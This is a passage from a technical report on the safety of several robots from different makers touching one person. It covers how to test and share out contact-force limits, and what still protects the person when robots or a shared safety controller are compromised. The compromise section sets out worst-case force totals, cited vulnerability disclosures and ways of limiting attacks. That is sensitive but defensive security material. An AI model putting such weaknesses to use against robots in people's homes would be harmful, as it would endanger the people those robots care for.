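Existing tests measure one contact at a time. ISO/PAS 5672, a 2023 specification for measuring forces and pressures in contact between people and robots, uses an instrument that imitates the body part being touched. The COVR procedure describes such a test for a factory robot arm that could trap someone against a fixed object.

The tester uses a spring-backed force sensor of the kind described earlier, with padding and a thin foil that records the highest pressure. The sensor's support must be at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, and the robot warms up for an hour before the collision. The test gives the peak force and peak pressure for the first half second and, separately, for the time after that. The tester repeats it three times for each combination of tool, workpiece, position and body part that the risk assessment identifies.

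Two such instruments side by side would not measure how one robot's movement changes the force at the other's contact. Suppose robots A and B hold their positions on the front and back of a chest with a stiffness of 25 N/mm. If A then advances by 2 mm, the force rises by 50 N at both contacts, although B has not moved. If each robot instead presses on its own instrument with a rigid frame between them, A's reading rises by 50 N and B's does not change, because the frame takes the load.

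Pressure foils that store only their highest reading also cannot show whether two peaks came at the same moment. Adding the peaks is cautious, but it can mean rejecting a pair of robots that never pressed hard at the same time.

A dummy for several robots would therefore need a soft trunk that passes force from one side to the other, jointed limbs, and sensors in every body region that share one clock. With those, a tester could measure:

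- the resultant, summed and squeeze forces at every moment
- the difference between the dummy's total and the total that the robots report
- the delay between the limit and the moment when the last robot backs off
- the load that remains after every robot has stopped

A limited literature search found no published test of this kind. The closest was *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), in which He, Yuan and colleagues used one Franka arm to push a care-training manikin that had a soft surface and movable joints. They recorded force and indentation and used the results to adjust a simulated patient. They did not measure how the manikin recovered after the arm withdrew, and a test of release would need that measurement.

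Simulated bathing tasks by He and colleagues show why a tester should check where and how hard a robot touches a person, as well as whether it finishes the job. One control program completed 102 of 140 runs, but only 79 still counted as successes after the team checked that the robot had touched the right part of the body and stayed within a force limit of 35 N for the arm or 21 N for the abdomen. To be cautious, the team set these limits at 35% of published values for the onset of pain.

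The number of tests grows quickly when robots work together. If the risk assessment lists 12 cases for robot A and 10 for robot B, testing each robot alone takes 22 cases, or 66 runs if each is run three times. Testing every case of A with every case of B takes 120 cases, or 360 runs. COVR also requires new validation after any change to a robot's program. Home robots updated by two companies on different schedules would rarely be running the same combination of programs that was tested.

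A less expensive method is to test each robot separately. The manufacturer would show that its robot never exceeds its share by more than a stated error, reduces its force within a stated time, and ignores an expired share. Two robots with shares of 60 N and errors of 10 N each would then apply at most 140 N in total, whatever tools they carry. After an update, the manufacturer would repeat only its own robot's tests. The joint test on the dummy could focus on cases this sum leaves out, such as A pushing the person into B or both robots pulling on the same blanket.

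Prather and Keller suggest that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods for humanoids, the engineering association IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. A test for groups of robots from different manufacturers would need all three, so it could easily end up with a method but no agreed force limit.

### Acceptance checks for a home with two makes of robot

Before robots from two manufacturers touch the same person, someone should test them on a dummy in the room where they will work. The table continues the earlier example, with a 140 N limit on the summed force, an error of 10 N per robot and a budget of 120 N. The values are proposals, not requirements from any standard.

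| Check | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Force readings | Has each robot press on the dummy alone, lightly and then at its full share | The robot's figure stays within 10 N of the dummy's |
| Competing requests | Has A ask for 90 N and B for 60 N at the same time | The dummy's total never exceeds 140 N |
| Lost network | Turns off the wireless network while A holds 75 N and B holds 45 N | A falls to 60 N within 0.56 s; B stays at or below 45 N for at least 0.66 s |
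| Late message | Holds back a message that grants A 75 N until after its expiry time | A ignores the message and stays at or below 60 N |
| Third robot, linked | Brings robot C within reach of the dummy | C stays clear until A and B have lowered their shares and confirmed it |
| Third robot, not linked | Repeats this with C's connection turned off | A and B back off and an alarm sounds |
| Emergency stop | Presses the button on B while both robots press | Both stop, then back off on a separate command |
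| Lost power | Cuts B's power while it presses | A backs off, and the controller goes on counting B's force |
| Wrong identity | Gives the dummy a different label in each robot | The controller still counts one person |

The times for the lost network come from the earlier example of expiring shares. The tester should add any allowance for clock differences to B's wait.

A late message is more dangerous than a missing one because it may look valid. If robot A uses an old grant of 75 N after the controller has given that force to robot B, their combined shares exceed the total force limit. Robot A should therefore check the grant's expiry time against its own clock, and the tester should set that clock slightly wrong to see whether the allowance for clock error is large enough.

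The third robot, C, changes the limits for the others even before it touches anyone. With three robots in reach, the error allowance is 30 N and the budget falls from 120 N to 110 N. The current shares of 75 N for A and 45 N for B then exceed the budget by a total of 10 N. Their fallback shares of 60 N each are also too high, because splitting 110 N equally among three robots gives 36 N each, rounded down. If the controller admitted C with 36 N and left the other shares unchanged, a network failure could lead to a reported total of 156 N and a real total of 186 N.

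If robot C has no link to the controller, it follows only its manufacturer's limit, which could be 140 N for the chest. Robots A and B might each apply up to 70 N at the same time, for a total of 280 N. A and B can bring the total back to 140 N by withdrawing, but only if a camera or another external sensor detects C. If they are supporting the person's weight, they must hold their position instead and call for help.

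The tester should repeat the first four checks after every software update, and all of them when a new make of robot joins the group. Few families could do this themselves, which is another reason to expect such groups to appear first where a care provider manages the robots.

### A common message or an outside monitor

Manufacturers could plausibly agree on a small message containing a stop command, a share, an expiry time and the unused part of the share. None of this would reveal how a robot's control software works. VDA 5050 is an encouraging precedent, because the industry has already agreed on timed permissions that robots of different makes can use. Its version rules allow optional fields in minor updates, and anyone may propose a change. Customers could speed up agreement. For example, a large hospital group could make the message a condition of purchase. Franklin told ZDNet Korea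 that standards are not law, but that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification.

The fleet protocols VDA 5050 and the draft of ISO 21423 both exclude safety requirements, which are the part most likely to affect liability. This is a reason to doubt that manufacturers will quickly agree on a shared force message. A manufacturer that accepts force limits from another company's controller has to trust that controller, and one that reports its own robot's force creates a record that lawyers could use after an injury. It may also prefer to sell the customer a second robot of its own. These motives are inferred from the companies' position, and none of the sources here studies them, but they would explain slow progress on a technically simple message.

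An outside monitor, such as a bed with load cells and a camera, could come from a company that makes no robots. It needs no force data from the robots and would keep working when a family bought a robot of another make. But it has the weaknesses of outside sensing, especially for a squeeze from two sides, and it cannot divide the total force limit among the robots unless they can accept individual limits.

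The monitor would still need some agreement with the manufacturers, because it must be able to reduce the force as well as measure it. Industrial arms have an input for a protective stop that the monitor could use. Many home robots may have no such input, and because they run on batteries, cutting the power to the room would not stop them. Even a robot that stops may keep pressing on the person. The monitor therefore needs at least two commands that robots from every manufacturer obey, one to hold and one to back off.

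The most likely first step is an outside monitor combined with those two commands, because it requires the least from each manufacturer. Shares are more likely to appear first in groups of robots that one company supplies and is responsible for. A buyer who wants to combine robots from two manufacturers before then should ask each one whether another device can order its robot to back away, how long the robot takes to do so, and whether it still responds when its own network connection is down.

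## What still works when robots or the controller are compromised

A command to back away protects the person only if the robot carries it out. A compromised robot may ignore commands, exceed its share of the force limit and report false force readings. The risk to the person depends less on the cause of the compromise than on how many robots it affects at once.

The table considers four robots with a shared safety controller and outside sensors. The entries follow from how each method works, not from tests.

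| What is compromised | Fixed shares | Assigned shares | Interlocks | Outside sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Work in the other three, because each enforces its own share | Work in part: the controller can cut the other robots' shares but not the compromised robot's force | Work if the stop circuit acts directly on the motors, not through the robot's software | Works, because it does not use the robot's reports |
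| All robots of one make | Work only in robots of other makes | Fail if most robots are of that make, because most of the reports may be false | Work if the stop circuit bypasses the software that those robots share | Works if the sensors do not share that software |
| The shared safety controller | Work if robots refuse any share above the fixed one | Fail, because the controller can grant every robot too much | Work if the wires run directly between robots, not through the controller | Works only if the sensors can stop the robots without the controller |
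| Everything on the network | Fail, unless hardware limits the force | Fail | Work only as wiring that no software can override | Works only if the sensors are wired straight to the stop circuit |

Fixed shares protect against a compromised controller only if the robots refuse larger shares, but refusing them gives up the main advantage of having a controller. In the earlier example with two of four robots idle, the controller gave one robot 65 N. If all four robots accept shares that large, a compromised controller can raise their total to 260 N. If they accept anything up to the 140 N limit for one contact on the chest, the total can reach 560 N.

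### How large the total can get

Suppose that f of N robots are compromised and each can apply a force H, while the others keep to a share b. The summed force can then reach

fH + (N − f)b

When four robots share a 100 N limit equally, each may apply up to 25 N (b). If one is compromised and can apply up to 140 N (H), the possible total rises to 215 N, which is 140 N from that robot and 75 N from the other three.

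The total contact force can be higher when the controller assigns the shares. If the compromised robots request no force, the controller may give the whole 100 N budget to the others. The total can then reach fH + 100 N, as long as at least one robot is unaffected.

| Compromised robots | Total with fixed shares | Total with assigned shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 N | 100 N |
| 1 | 215 N | 240 N |
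| 2 | 330 N | 380 N |
| 3 | 445 N | 520 N |
| 4 | 560 N | 560 N |

These totals leave out sensor errors, which could add 10 N for each unaffected robot. Even without these errors, one compromised robot is enough to push the total over the 140 N limit. It would take two to reach the average load of about 276 N in the sandbag experiment.

If an outside sensor detects the overload, the unaffected robots can withdraw. With fixed shares, their withdrawal reduces the total force from 215 N to 140 N when one robot is compromised, but only from 445 N to 420 N when three are.

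The formula also assumes that unaffected robots give way. If a compromised robot pushes someone's chest with 140 N and an unaffected robot holds its position behind their back, the force on the back can reach 140 N too, however small the unaffected robot's share is.

### How hard one robot can press

The 140 N value for H is optimistic because it assumes the robot's own force limit still works. If that limit is only a software setting, whoever controls the software can remove it, and H becomes the maximum force the robot can physically exert.

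A robot that can lift 15 kg can apply at least 147 N, the weight of that load. Beijing Daily reports that China's new humanoid standards recommend that robots doing heavy work be able to move more than 15 kg. The drafter calls such figures minimums, so many humanoids may be much stronger.

A freestanding robot also can't press down steadily with more than its own weight unless it grips something fixed. The next table applies this limit to a robot weighing 35 kg and to one weighing 66 kg, the average in Prather and Keller's survey of humanoids.

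| What limits the robot | H | Total, one of four compromised | Total, all four compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A force limit that still works | 140 N | 215 N | 560 N |
| Strength just sufficient to lift 15 kg | 147 N | 222 N | 588 N |
| The weight of a 35 kg robot | 343 N | 418 N | 1,372 N |
| The weight of a 66 kg robot | 647 N | 722 N | 2,588 N |

The last total is about the steady load that Kroll and colleagues calculated would make an adult man's ribcage fail. There probably isn't room for four humanoids to put their full weight on one chest, but two could apply 1,294 N.

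A robot's weight doesn't limit how hard it can squeeze someone between its two arms, because the arms push against each other. Its weight also doesn't limit the peak force of an impact. In the spring model used earlier, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg that hits a clamped chest at 1 m/s produces a peak of about 500 N. A complete limit on H therefore has to cover speed as well as steady force.

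### Agreement does not make a number true

Robots that divide the force budget among themselves depend on one another's messages, and a compromised robot can send different numbers to different robots. Byzantine agreement methods let the unaffected robots settle on the same value anyway.

Three robots can't reliably agree on how much force each is using if one of them is compromised and their messages are unsigned. Suppose robot C reports 60 N to A and 0 N to B. When B asks A what C reported, A answers 60 N. B cannot tell whether C sent two different numbers or A changed the one it received.

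Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. A, B and D each pass on the number they received from C, so all three have the same set of numbers and can apply the same rule to it. For example, they can take the majority or, if there is none, assume that C is using its full share. N participants can tolerate f compromised ones only if N is greater than 3f, so it takes four participants to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two. The participants need not all be robots, so the fourth could be a bed sensor with its own computer.

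Digital signatures remove this requirement, provided that messages arrive on time. Each robot signs its messages with its own secret key. If C signs two different numbers, A and B can detect the contradiction by comparing them. But if all robots of one make share a key, a compromised robot can sign messages as any other robot of that make.

Agreement prevents a compromised robot from giving the same share of the force budget to several others. Suppose four robots, A to D, each have a share of 25 N and may give it to another robot. Without agreement, a compromised C could send its 25 N to A, B and D at the same time. Each would raise its share to 50 N, and with C pressing at 140 N, the total could reach 290 N. With agreement, only one robot would accept the 25 N, and the total could reach 240 N. Not allowing transfers is safer still, because the total could then reach only 215 N.

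Agreement between the robots cannot correct a false number that C sends to everyone. If C presses with 140 N but reports 5 N, the others will agree on 5 N. If the other three robots press with 25 N each, the agreed total is 80 N but the real total is 215 N. More messages between the robots would not help, because only C measures C's force. Load cells in the bed would reveal the 135 N difference, but only if the robots were pressing down.

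### Known incidents

There are publicly known cases of robots of one make sharing a flaw and of an attack on safety controllers. None of the cases described here involved several robots pressing on a person.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the G1 humanoid. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw could give an attacker full control of a robot, and the researchers said that one infected robot could infect others nearby without any user action. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

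According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the affected models share firmware (the software built into the robot). The four-legged robots and the humanoids therefore had the same weakness, so choosing different models would not have protected a buyer.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two further flaws, both in the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Laflamme tested the attack's spread only between two robots in one room, and that a change Unitree made to its cloud service in July blocks the demonstrated attack. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a firmware update Unitree released in September reportedly blocks it too, but Laflamme has not checked that fix.

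Shared credentials can have the same effect as shared software. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), Makris found in May 2026 that access to one Yarbo garden robot effectively gave access to the company's fleet, which TechSpot puts at about 11,000 devices. Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings and promised separate credentials for each robot. The company later announced that it had retired the old fleet-wide passwords but was still building the system of separate credentials.

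The clearest precedent for a compromised safety controller is Triton, malware that attackers used against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that Triton targeted the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically before the attackers could use the malware's full capabilities.

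Triton shows that attackers can reach a dedicated safety system and that luck may play a part in stopping them. The plant could also be shut down safely, which may not be true of a group of robots.

The FBI recommends isolated safety networks, locked cabinets, physical keys for changing the controller's program, and one-way links for software that reads the controller's data. The keys and cabinets would suit a shared safety controller for robots, but isolation would be harder because the controller has to receive force readings from the robots. Each robot therefore gives an attacker a possible way in. The controller could reduce that risk by accepting only a few numbers in a fixed format.

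Modern Robotics reports that only 127 of the 255 robot-specific flaws in a database launched in December 2026 had a confirmed fix. The group behind the database judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own assessment, not a count of attacks. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

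### Force limits in the hardware

A limit built into the mechanism can work even if every computer in the room is compromised. The manufacturer can use weaker motors, a clutch that slips above a set torque, or an electrical part that limits motor current and that software cannot adjust. To keep the total below 140 N with all N robots compromised, each must satisfy

H ≤ 140 N / N

Dividing a 140 N total equally limits each robot to 70 N if there are two and 35 N if there are four. Four robots sharing a 70 kg person's weight equally must each supply 172 N, so robots limited to 35 N could not lift that person. A home might need a separate hoist for lifting and weak robots for everything else.

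The contact force that a torque limit allows also depends on the direction of the push and the point of contact. Suppose a straight, horizontal arm is 0.6 m long and weighs 4 kg, with its centre of mass halfway along. To push up with 35 N at the hand, the shoulder needs 21 N·m for the push and about 12 N·m to hold up the arm, so the manufacturer sets the clutch to slip at 33 N·m. When the arm pushes down, its weight adds to the motor's torque, and the hand can press with about 74 N before the clutch slips. The elbow, half as far from the shoulder, can press with about 148 N.

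A spring that balances the arm's weight would reduce these forces to 35 N at the hand and 70 N at the elbow. It would add cost and bulk, and an installer would still have to test the part of the arm that can press hardest, not just the hand. The clutch would not limit the load if the whole robot fell on someone.

### A stop circuit that software cannot override

With a separate stop circuit, the robots don't have to be made weaker. The circuit cuts power to the motors directly, so the robot's main computer cannot keep them running. A person can trigger it with a button, or a sensor can trigger it without using the network. For example, load cells in a bed could open a relay when the load rises too far above the person's weight.

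The circuit also has to stay open until someone resets it at the robot, so that compromised software can't cancel the emergency stop. Malwarebytes reports that an attacker could re-arm a Yarbo mower remotely after a person had pressed its emergency stop.

Cutting the power may still leave the load in place or make a humanoid fall. A spring could lift a pressing arm when the power goes off, but the arm's brakes would have to stay open without power, and its motors would have to work against the spring in normal use. A robot that lifts people would need brakes that hold without power, so one design could not easily do both jobs.

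Wires work well for arms fixed beside a bed but not for mobile robots. A mobile robot could carry a small radio receiver, separate from its main computer, that cuts the motor power unless it keeps receiving a valid signal. This adds a second safety device to every robot and allows radio interference to stop all of them.

Attackers can exploit a stop channel. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes flaws in a four-legged robot's controller app that let an outsider on the robot's network control its movements and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw could prevent the operator from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix when it published the advisory in July.

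An attacker could stop the robots halfway through a lift, freeze them while they are pressing on the person's chest, or cause false stops until the owner switches off the interlock. A physical stop button should work without a password, because a carer may need it at once, but a stop command sent over a network should be signed.

Because the reset is local, the release within a trapped person's reach should be mechanical. Designers should also assume that someone will eventually trigger the stop at the worst moment, and test that case.

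### Signed updates

A signed update carries a signature that the manufacturer creates with a secret key. The robot checks the signature before installing the update and rejects the update if anyone has changed it. The robot should also check its software each time it starts and refuse older versions, because an old version may have a valid signature and a known flaw.

Signatures do not make the manufacturer's own software safe, because every robot will accept a bad update if the company signs it. Owners of Yarbo's robots could change the shared password, but TechSpot reports that the next firmware update restored the default.

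The manufacturer has to protect the signing key for as long as the robots are in use, because anyone who steals it can update the whole fleet. If the manufacturer does not repair a robot, strict signing can also prevent the owner from repairing it. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that an owner needs to "hack the robot to secure it for real".

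Staggering updates limits the damage from a bad one. If a care provider updated one of its four robots each week, a bad update would at first affect only one robot, and the total force on a person could reach 215 N instead of 560 N. But a security fix would reach the last robot three weeks after the first. An urgent fix may justify updating all the robots at once, but they should not touch anyone until the provider has tested them.

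### Different makes

Buying robots of different makes reduces the chance that one flaw affects all of them, as long as they don't share important software. It also gives the group more separate ways to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each make independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year.

| Four robots | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | All four compromised |
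|---|---|---|---|
| All of one make | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four different makes | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |

Using robots from different manufacturers therefore makes the total more likely to exceed 140 N but much less likely to reach 560 N. This is worthwhile if people can survive the smaller overload, but not if a single strong robot could already kill the person. The robots also need a common set of messages, which manufacturers have not yet agreed on, and the owner has to track several update schedules.

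Diverse design matters more for the outside sensors than for the robots. A bed monitor with its own simple electronics is a better check than a camera system from the robots' manufacturer, because the camera system might share the robots' flaws.

### Fewer robots within reach

Keeping robots out of reach of the person is the easiest way to reduce the total force. If only one robot can reach the person and its hardware limits it to 140 N, the steady force from robots can't exceed 140 N. With two such robots in reach, it could be as high as 280 N.

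The count of robots that could press on a person has to include every robot that could reach them, not just those with a task there. At 0.5 m/s, a compromised robot 5 m away would arrive in ten seconds. A rule in its own software to stay away can't be relied on once it is compromised, but a closed door it cannot open, a short fixed rail that limits its travel, or a switch that disconnects its battery would still work.

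Locking a robot out is less convenient, and a robot behind a locked door could not help with a two-robot lift or fetch a phone after a fall. A carer could let it in for a particular task and send it out afterwards, which is practical in a care home with staff but less so for someone who lives alone.

For a home with several robots, it is probably best to first reduce the number within reach of a person, then add a stop circuit that needs no network, and then choose robots with the lowest hardware force limit that still lets them do their jobs. Signed updates and using robots from different manufacturers also help, but neither limits the force a robot can apply once it is compromised.

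### Security duties in European law

Two European laws will require manufacturers to address some of these risks. One is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), whose essential safety requirements include a section on "protection against corruption". According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), unauthorised interference, including a cyber-attack, must not create a hazardous situation, and the misuse manufacturers must foresee will explicitly include malicious acts by third parties.

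Haufe's *EU-Maschinenverordnung 2023/1230* (2023) explains that manufacturers must rule out tampering with safety functions such as the emergency stop, and gives digitally signed control software as one possible measure. The machine must also be able to collect evidence of changes to its software, authorised or not. After an injury, that record could help investigators find out which robot had exceeded its share of the force limit.

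The law also affects the choice of sensors. According to Gowling WLG, an independent body will have to assess machinery whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A camera system that learned to estimate contact force might need this assessment, but a load cell and a relay would not.

The Regulation excludes some household appliances if other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner may qualify, but a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a robot that lifts people does.

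The Cyber Resilience Act is broader and covers products with digital elements in general. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs* gives 11 December 2027 as the date for full compliance. Duties to report incidents and vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, which the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms.

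Both laws place these duties mainly on each product's manufacturer. They give buyers good grounds to ask whether software can override a robot's stop and how long the manufacturer will supply security updates. None of the public accounts cited here mentions a limit on the total force that several compromised robots can apply.
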